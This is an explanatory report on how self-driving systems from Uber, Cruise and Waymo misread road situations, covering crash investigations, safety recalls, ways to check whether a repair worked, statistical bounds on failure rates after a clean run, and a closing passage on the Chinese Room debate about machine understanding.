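The software based each forecast on the object's earlier positions and on a goal that depended on the object's label. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An object labeled unknown had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, and with them the evidence that the woman had been walking across the road the whole time.

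The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In ISO 21448 terms, that omission is a gap in the specification.

Both the identification and the forecast were therefore wrong, and the forecast was arguably the more serious failure. A human driver at night may be unable to tell whether a shape ahead is a person or a bicycle but can still see that it is moving into the lane. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted the collision without ever labeling her correctly.

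#### The braking delay

Uber had limited how hard the software could brake, to 7 m/s², and how quickly it could increase the braking, to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

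The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the crash within its limits. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The car covered almost 19 metres in that second. It then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

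Braking at the full 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, if the brakes had responded immediately. The misreading delayed the software until it could no longer prevent the crash, and the braking design then made the crash worse. An investigator who stopped at the first wrong step would have missed the problem with the braking design.

#### The operator

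The operator in the car was the last safeguard in Tempe. A separate camera facing inwards showed her looking down towards her phone, then back at the road about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

"Probable cause" can mislead a reader who wants to know why the software failed. The operator's distraction explains only why nobody stepped in when it did.

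Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber told the NTSB that this version recognised the pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the test doesn't establish which change would have saved her. The result also comes from Uber's own simulation.

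### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

Cruise commissioned two inquiries, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and examined what the company had told officials, but left the safety of the cars to engineers. Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise filed Quinn Emanuel's report with a California regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports and notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

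Exponent concluded that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman's timeline shows that this was only partly true.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds before | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other vehicle are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
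| 2.9 seconds before | The other vehicle hits her, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| 2.0 seconds before | The software stops tracking her, and afterwards does so only intermittently |
| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0.25 seconds before | The software commands braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead |
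| Impact | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software identifies a side collision |
| 1.8 seconds after | The car stops, then starts moving again a twentieth of a second later |
| 8.8 seconds after | The car stops for good |

The first misreading was a failure to forecast the collision. The software predicted both paths but didn't account for the chance that they would meet, perhaps because neither led to the Cruise car. The car didn't need to predict where the pedestrian would land to slow down after a collision a few feet away, though some of Cruise's staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track her through such an event.

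The second misreading caused the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's software often pulled the car over out of traffic but in other cases kept it still, depending partly on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In San Francisco it mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, as Cruise told the regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). The car also didn't register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

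Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, so the main error was the software's misreading of what had happened. The mistake is easier to understand because the car's body partly hid the pedestrian from the lidar. But her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without finding out more. This was a comprehension failure because the definition compares the system with a competent person.

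The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The software had not recognised that anyone was there. The car stopped early because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

#### What the remote assistants knew

The fifth question is only partly answered. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then, so they were too late to stop it from setting off. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably hit.

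The assistants reported seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing bumps, and Koopman concludes that they seem to have known of the dragging almost immediately. Cruise's crisis team worked out for itself early the next morning that the pedestrian had been dragged. But Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the assistants saw that evening. This is a serious gap for an investigator, because it is hard to tell a person's mistake from a poor view or a late connection without the images and their timing.

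What people conclude from a recording can also depend on its length. The car sent the assistants a three-second clip that contained only the collision. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended just before its car hit the pedestrian. At most of the first meetings with officials, Cruise tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but connection problems disrupted or may have disrupted playback, and Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging aloud. In a later letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for crash video that continues until the event is over, including anything after the impact.

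The safety recall and the timeline differ on where the pedestrian was just before the Cruise car ran over her. Cruise wrote that the other vehicle had propelled her onto the ground in front of the Cruise car, and that the fault could recur with a pedestrian positioned low on the ground. Koopman found that she was at least partly on the car's bonnet before it ran over her. If Koopman is right, tests that use only a person lying in the road would be too narrow. Cruise said that its updated software, intended for all 950 affected systems, would have kept the car stationary in the October crash.

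### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

In both of these crashes, the software lost track of a person or misidentified her. Waymo's cars, by contrast, detected school buses and slowed or stopped for them as the law requires, but then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a feature that keeps its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature already existed, but a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then inferred that they might be impeding it, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way.

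The five questions place the error at the third step. The sensors detected the bus, and the software identified it well enough to stop for it, but the new method of predicting intentions then led the car to treat a vehicle as waiting to get past. The exact forecast is unknown because Waymo hasn't published the predicted paths. The car's response, at the fourth step, would make sense for an ordinary city bus trying to pull out, but it was illegal next to a school bus with its stop arm extended.

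A wrong goal is another possible diagnosis, and it is partly right. A competent driver who thought they were blocking a school bus would still know that the stop arm required them to wait, but the software put keeping out of the way first. The misreading also mattered. By Waymo's account, the feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, so a car that read the situation correctly would probably have waited.

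Waymo's fix changed those priorities. A car with the new software should no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. This is a sensible safeguard because it should work regardless of why the software determines that the car is in the way. But Waymo doesn't say it corrected the prediction. If the software still mispredicts what a stopped bus will do, that error could cause trouble in another situation.

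To catch the problem, engineers needed a test in which a school bus stays still with its signals on, other vehicles wait behind it, and enough time passes for the car to stop waiting and drive on. The car would pass only if it stayed put until the bus retracted its stop arm. A test of whether the cars could detect school buses would not have been enough, because the August release could have passed it as easily as the previous release.

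#### How the failure came to light

Waymo's own monitoring recorded an early case, but outsiders brought the problem to the regulator.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, and Waymo's field monitoring picks up the event |
| 22 September | A Waymo car in Atlanta stops for a school bus and then drives around it near children getting off |
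| 25 September | A Waymo car commits the first of 12 violations for which the company later reports a citation |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in such events, identify the behaviour and develop a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
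| 14 November | The last of the 12 violations takes place |
| 10 December | Waymo files a safety recall |

Waymo and NHTSA may be describing the same event on 22 September, although in Waymo's account the car slowed, while in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) it first stopped.

Waymo had a record of the 22 September case, but determined that it was the first known example of the fault only after its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common.

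Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone catching a car as it passed a bus. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask about the 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented, whether the company had fixed the software, and whether it planned a safety recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

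The district's count of 19 incidents and Waymo's count of 12 citations could both be correct, because some incidents may not have led to a citation and Waymo counted only the citations it attributed to this behaviour. But if some of the incidents outside Waymo's count had a different cause, the November fix may not have addressed it.

The district also reported that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo had issued an update. Because Waymo took until 17 November to update every car, some of the five could have involved cars still running the old software. The software version in each car's log would show whether they did, and NHTSA asked for it.

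Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour and argued that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the risk, but cars are meant to stop so that the safety of a child who steps out from behind a bus doesn't depend on a last-second reaction. The Austin district's letter described a car that drove on while a student was still in the road, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

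### The remote assistant's "No" in Austin

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the company finished updating its cars, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video.

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped on an undivided street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo car, which had nobody inside, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed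 it.

There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and people were driving five of them.

| Question | What the preliminary account supports |
|---|---|
| Did the sensors pick up the bus? | Almost certainly, since the car stopped for it |
| Did the software identify it? | It identified a possible school bus, but either was unsure about the signals or had to ask |
| Did it forecast what would happen next? | Unknown |
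| Did it choose the right response? | It stopped and asked for help, which was right, and then acted on a wrong answer |
| Did the human adviser make a mistake? | The answer was wrong, but the reason is unknown |

This handover was better than the invented one about "parked" cars, because the question didn't assume that it was safe to go and was about the fact that mattered. It still failed because the car needed only one answer from one person to proceed. If the car's cameras had detected the stop arms, its software could have checked the reply against what they detected and asked again, or waited until the bus retracted the arms.

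It isn't clear from the published account what the assistant saw. If the images were clear, the assistant may have overlooked the signals or answered too quickly, and Waymo might need better training or a second opinion. If the images were blurred, delayed or taken from an angle that hid the stop arms, Waymo would have to change what the car sends, because a more careful assistant could make the same mistake.

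The passing traffic may also have contributed to the error. Shepardson writes that the other vehicles prompted the Waymo car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the software uses human drivers' behaviour as evidence of what the law requires, the three cars that passed first could have lowered its confidence that the bus's signals were on. The assistant may have seen those cars too. The car's logs could show whether the traffic changed the software's assessment.

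Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but that doesn't explain why the Waymo car did. A person who sees the stop arm and drives on may be impatient or ignorant of the law. The Waymo car had already stopped, and it moved only after receiving false information. Engineers who treated both as the same failure would learn little about how to prevent either.

The NTSB also knows of an incident two days later, involving a Waymo car and a school bus on a special-needs route. It has published few details, and they give no reason to assume that remote assistance played a part.

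### The query into whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry (RQ26006) into the fix. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified during its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished updating its cars. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, as Coglianese reports, and remains open.

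The majority of incidents could have happened after the fix even if Waymo's cars now pass school buses less often, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and much more time has passed since. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders can't work out the rate. Still, a complete fix would have ended the incidents caused by this fault. Either the fix was incomplete, or some of the later incidents have another cause, as the January one in Austin may.

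Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were on holiday for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act on it.

Another open question is whether the problem began in August 2025. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that month's release. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it considered earlier similar incidents highly likely, given how many miles the cars had driven and what it had learned from Waymo. Both could be right if some cars had passed school buses before August for other reasons.

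| Unresolved question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the assistant in Austin answer "No"? | The images the assistant received, with the time of each |
| Did passing traffic affect the Waymo car? | The car's assessment of the signals before and after each vehicle passed |
| What caused the incidents after the fix? | The software version, labels, predicted paths and remote assistance in each case |
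| Did cars pass school buses before August 2025? | Logs of earlier encounters with stopped school buses |

The NTSB says it is still investigating all aspects of the January incident, along with the similar ones in Austin, and intends to issue safety recommendations. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA's inquiry could lead to a wider safety recall sooner, but the agency has not yet found that the fix failed.

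## Checking whether a repair worked and how often failures remain

The public record doesn't show how much Waymo's school bus fix helped, but it has more detail on the company's problem with closed freeway lanes. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. The company released a software fix in June and sent the cars back onto freeways, and in October and November they entered closed lanes another 11 times.

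The June remedy didn't end the problem, but it may have made it much rarer. The cars could have met far more closures in the autumn than in the spring, so an investigator needs to know the number of failures per closure as well as the total.

### Closed freeway lanes

The spring dates below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Most of the autumn dates come from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), two articles about a later filing.

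| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars in Phoenix do the same |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee begins meetings that lead to limits on freeway driving until the company has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
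| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software in 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight times |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing freeway traffic |
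| 11 November | California's freeway restriction takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second safety recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

Some reports give other dates because they refer to different steps. Waymo's safety board decided on the first safety recall on 8 June, NHTSA dates the company's report to 12 June, and the two public versions of the filing are dated 17 June and 2 July. The 17 June version describes the remedy as still to come, although the July version dates the first updates to 16 June. Waymo probably wrote the earlier version a few days before 17 June. California announced its restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

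Waymo's explanation of the spring entries covers two different faults. The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, which is a comprehension failure. For the Bay Area, the company says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognised the closure but entered it to avoid another hazard had a wrong goal. The filing doesn't specify how many of the seven cars had each fault, and an engineer checking the repair would need a separate test for each.

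The June software addressed both faults. According to the July filing, it improves recognition of construction zones, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures in advance and gave remote assistance more ability to help a car that enters one.

Two changes in the June software, slowing down inside construction zones and responding better to emergency vehicles, apply only when the car detects a possible construction zone. The car that tried to pass police on 10 November was in a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. If the software detected no sign of construction, the improved response to emergency vehicles would not have applied. Hogan, in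 *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a first traffic break but staying behind the police cars.

Waymo's update of 6 November had a different aim, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins quotes from the filing. A car that encounters fewer closures will enter fewer of them, even if it is no better at recognising them. Three days after the update, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

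The filing also appears to describe the autumn fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins attributes those words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but the link leads to Waymo's filing. The phrase again combines recognizing closed lanes with responding to them, so the public can't tell whether the June software fixed only one of these problems.

### Repairing the software or avoiding the situation

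When a system misreads a situation, its maker can improve the reading or keep the system out of the situation. Waymo did the latter with flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, the Miami Herald reports. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. It may have misjudged the depth, or judged the depth correctly but given too little weight to the danger.

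That same day, Waymo tightened weather-related limits and changed the cars' maps to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. The company was still working on a final remedy when it filed the safety recall on 6 May, and NHTSA then told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

Narrowing the limits was a sensible first step because it took hours and didn't require anyone to understand the fault. But the fault is still in the software. If a water main bursts on a dry day, weather controls won't keep a car away, and the car may behave as it did in San Antonio. Narrower limits also remove the evidence an engineer would need, because a fleet that rarely encounters deep water will have few flood incidents whether or not its cars can handle a flood.

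Freeway closures now present the same difficulty. California has barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company has stopped freeway trips elsewhere while it works on a fix. If no car enters a closed freeway lane all winter, that will therefore not show whether the software has improved. The pause may also create other risks, because trips that would have used a freeway now take city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians.

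#### Police hand signals

Waymo filed another safety recall on 19 November, this time over how its cars behave at intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

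The car may have treated the instruction as over once the officer disappeared, whereas a competent driver would remember the signal and wait. If so, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed. It is easy to verify that every car has the new software, but that doesn't show whether the software works. Engineers could check this with a perturbation test in which a passing lorry hides the officer for one, three or ten seconds. The car should stay put each time, and move when the officer waves it on. Hogan raises harder cases, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving a car through a red light.

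| Measure | What it changes | What an engineer would need to count |
|---|---|---|
| June freeway software | How cars recognise closures and respond to them | Entries, out of all closures the cars meet |
| Flood restrictions | When and where cars drive | Flooded roads that the cars still meet |
| November freeway pause | Which roads cars use | Driverless cars that still end up on a freeway |
| Hand-signal update | How cars respond to a person directing traffic | Cars that move off too early, out of all that an officer stops |

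### Rates and the 3/*n* bound

A failure rate needs a count of failures and a measure of exposure, meaning the number of chances the system had to fail. For closed lanes:

rate = closures entered ÷ closures encountered

Waymo's June and July filings don't include the number of closures its cars encountered. The 13 spring entries fell within 38 days and the 11 autumn entries within 40, so the cars entered closed lanes at a similar pace. But they may have encountered many more closures in the autumn, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and its fleet has grown since. The encounter figures in this table are invented to show how much the rate of entries per closure depends on them.

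| Period | Entries | Closures encountered (invented) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 13 | 2,600 | 0.5% |
| Autumn, with about as many closures | 11 | 2,200 | 0.5% |
| Autumn, with ten times as many | 11 | 22,000 | 0.05% |

The June remedy would have had no measurable effect if the middle row were right, and would have removed nine-tenths of the problem if the last row were right. Waymo has the records to work out which is closer. Even the counts may be incomplete, since, according to the July filing, the safety committee considered "these and other events" when it restricted freeway driving in May.

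Failures per mile are a poor substitute for failures per encounter with a lane closure. Suppose a fleet doubles its freeway miles by adding daytime trips, when road crews close few lanes. If the cars meet no more closures than before and drive into the same number, their entries per mile fall by half, even though they are no better at recognising cones.

A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not log the closure, so a count of encounters with closed lanes based only on the cars' logs could miss these failures. Engineers can instead compare each car's route with the road agency's schedule of closures. For unscheduled closures, they can review video from a sample of trips.

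#### After a run with no failures

Suppose the repaired cars pass *n* closures without entering any. If the chance of entering is *p* each time, and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

A higher rate would have produced at least one entry more than 95% of the time.

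The invented spring rate, before the repair, was 0.5%. After 300 clean encounters, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%, twice the old rate. Even an unrepaired fleet would have a 22% chance of passing 300 closures without an entry. After 600 clean encounters, the bound drops to 0.5%, which is just enough to suggest an improvement. Showing that the repair had removed nine-tenths of the failures would take 6,000 clean encounters. A single entry among those 6,000 would raise the bound from 0.05% to about 0.08%.

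The published accounts mention no entries between 25 June, when the cars began returning to freeways, and 1 October. Those fourteen weeks are strong evidence that the repair worked only if the cars encountered many closures in that time. Engineers also have to choose *n* before they start counting, because if they look back for a long stretch without failures, they will probably find one, even in the record of a faulty fleet.

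California's restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, KQED reports. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) says the company will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Neither account mentions a numerical target. The DMV could set one by choosing the highest entry rate it would accept. If that were 1 in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters with no entries.

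Waymo can gather this data without sending driverless cars back to freeways, because it plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in each car. But a good specialist will take over before the car enters a closed lane, so a test in which no car enters one could still contain many failures. Each takeover at a closure has to count as a failure, unless a replay shows that the car would have stayed out by itself.

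Engineers also need to look for new errors that the repair introduces, which they could miss if they checked only whether cars stay out of closed lanes. Software that recognises construction more readily may slow down on an open freeway because of a few stray cones, with fast traffic behind it. The June software ranks construction zones above other hazards, which could make a car pass too close to a stalled vehicle to stay out of a closed lane.

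### Seven cars on one day

The 3/*n* bound assumes that encounters are independent, but encounters within a fleet often aren't. Waymo's cars run nearly identical software, and according to the July filing, an estimated 100% of the affected vehicles have the defect. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next one to arrive will probably misread it too.

All 13 spring entries happened on three days. It is unclear from the filing whether the seven Bay Area cars met the same closure, but the three cars in November did. An earlier recall is a clearer example. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024), one Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an angle, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. For estimating how often the cars misread towed vehicles, the two collisions were closer to one failure seen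 twice.

The same reasoning applies to successes. If one car reads a closure correctly, nine more correct passes through it add little. A standard correction from survey statistics converts *n* encounters into a smaller effective number:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of cars that meet each closure, and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten cars each meet the same 60 closures and none enters one, which gives 600 encounters without a failure.

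| *ρ* | Effective encounters | Upper bound on the entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2.75% |
| 1 | 60 | 5% |

The result is approximate, and engineers would have to estimate *ρ* from past cases. Still, it shows why a test needs many different layouts of cones, signs and barriers more than it needs many passes.

Human drivers make correlated mistakes too, since a badly placed cone can mislead dozens of them. But they differ in experience and attention, so some will notice what others miss. Failures from a shared fault are more likely to come in bursts, and one road crew may have to deal with several cars in a single shift.

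After one car in a fleet enters a closed lane, the company can keep every other car away from that stretch of road. The several minutes between the two collisions with the pickup truck might have been enough time to do this. A company could track how long it takes to block a location after the first failure and how many more cars reach it in the meantime.

### Fewer serious crashes than human drivers

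Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats from September 2026. When its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced the school bus safety recall in December 2025, he said the cars had "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians (about 92% fewer), according to Good Morning America's *Waymo to issue voluntary software recall after close calls*.

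To make such a comparison, an analyst divides the fleet's crashes of a given severity by its driverless miles. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. The roads have to be similar, and the analyst has to allow for minor crashes that people never report. Serious crashes are a sounder basis for comparison because the police usually learn of them, but they are so rare that the percentages are uncertain.

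The headline figures warrant caution, partly because they come from Waymo itself. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Waymo credits its record partly to avoiding the crashes they cause. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat, though a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis may reasonably compare them with the drivers it already has. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so much of its mileage probably comes from slower streets.

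Deaths are also too rare to support strong claims yet. Crashes kill about 1.2 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of Waymo's advantage than on its existence. A reduction of 95% means one serious crash where human drivers would have 20, and no plausible correction to the benchmark would eliminate a difference that large. The cars seem to have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do on the roads where the cars mostly operate.

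A self-driving fleet can have a low crash rate and still keep misreading the same situation. In an invented example, a fleet has one serious crash in a year, while human drivers would have 20 over the same distance. The fleet also misreads ten closed lanes as open and enters them that year, and one such entry in 200 leads to a serious crash. The misreading adds an average of 0.05 serious crashes a year, far too few to show up in the total. The crash rate would therefore be almost the same whether or not the misreading was repaired.

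The crash rate shows whether people are safer overall when these cars replace human drivers. A road crew working behind cones needs to know whether the cars can recognise and respect a closed lane, which is better measured by the entry rate. California's DMV based its decision on whether the cars could do this. Its spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present, a description that applies whether or not any of the entries caused a crash.

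Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries in the 13 spring entries, and Waymo reports none in the 11 autumn entries. With only 24 entries, the 3/*n* bound on the chance of a collision is 3/24, or 12.5% per entry, and correcting for entries that happened together would raise it. Hogan expects the cars' skill at avoiding obstacles to prevent most serious outcomes. That is plausible, but 24 entries without a collision or injury are too few to establish it.

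These figures also don't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at this task. Human drivers end up in closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would require their rate per closure, which the general crash benchmark doesn't include.

### What crash reports and incident databases leave out

Since 2021, an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but it was not designed to find misreadings. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one report from June 2026. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. Waymo had to report the crash because an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

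A count of serious crashes involving Waymo cars will therefore include one in which the Waymo car was standing still. The exact date and street names are also withheld from the public text, which wrongly places Scottsdale in California. Without an exact location, an outsider can't check whether a crash happened near a closure, a school or a flooded road.

The rule did not cover the 24 entries into closed freeway lanes because none involved a collision. In its 2024 investigation of Waymo, NHTSA separated collisions that the company had reported under the order from other incidents, such as cars driving in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic. Regulators mostly learn of such cases from complaints, videos and the companies themselves. In November another driver filmed the Waymo car trying to pass the police on Highway 280, and the video spread on social media.

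Safety recall filings fill part of the gap. They describe the fault and often list incidents that caused no harm. But a company files one only after deciding that its product has a safety defect, and it lists only the incidents it found and judged relevant. Waymo's June filing came about two months after the first incident it listed.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database cover many kinds of AI system and rely heavily on news coverage. They can alert developers to kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but they can't show how often a failure happens, because they don't record the times when a system handled the same situation correctly. Strange or alarming failures are also more likely to make the news than common ones. Pilots and air traffic controllers already send NASA confidential reports of close calls. A similar scheme for remote assistants and road crews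 would uncover more harmless misreadings, but it still wouldn't measure how often systems faced the situations in which they could fail.

A company could supply that measure when it announces a repair. For closed lanes, it would publish how many times its cars entered one, how many separate closures those entries involved, how many closures its cars met in total, and how it counted them. It would give these figures for each software version, along with how often test drivers took over and how often a car stopped for a closure that wasn't there. A careful company would need most of this information anyway to decide whether to send its cars back.

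Crash reporting rules don't apply to AI tutors, so a developer has to collect the evidence itself. Suppose it has repaired a tutor that used to mistake the whole-number rule for a slip. The developer should measure exposure by counting pieces of student work that show the rule, since even thousands of geometry lessons wouldn't test the repair. If the repaired tutor identifies the rule in 100 such pieces without a miss, its miss rate could still be as high as 3%. The rate could be higher if the 100 pieces came from a few classes doing the same exercise, because students answering the same question often explain their mistakes in similar words.

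## What the dispute over machine understanding implies for reliability

If a repaired tutor recognises the whole-number rule in 100 pieces of student work, that is good evidence that it will recognise the rule in similar work. It is weaker evidence that the tutor will recognise the rule in a drawing, because it may have been relying on something in the written explanations that a drawing lacks. How well a good record predicts performance on other kinds of work depends on how the system gets its answers, which is much of what researchers argue about when they ask whether machines understand anything.

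Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Part of the disagreement is over what "understanding" means, and there are four common accounts of it. For an engineer, the differences between these accounts matter only where they lead to different expectations about failures.

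### Symbols without meaning

In a 1980 paper, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and using a rulebook to answer notes in Chinese, which he could not read. He could match shapes to produce replies that passed for a native speaker's without learning what they meant. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacked, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's target is functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles rather than by the material that plays them.

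Critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system might understand Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that a person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, leaving no other parts to do the understanding, and still not know a word of Chinese. Critics can say that memorising the rules would create a second system in the same head. The replies in Chinese can't settle the dispute, because they are perfect by assumption. A car could therefore lack understanding in Searle's sense and still never misread a queue.

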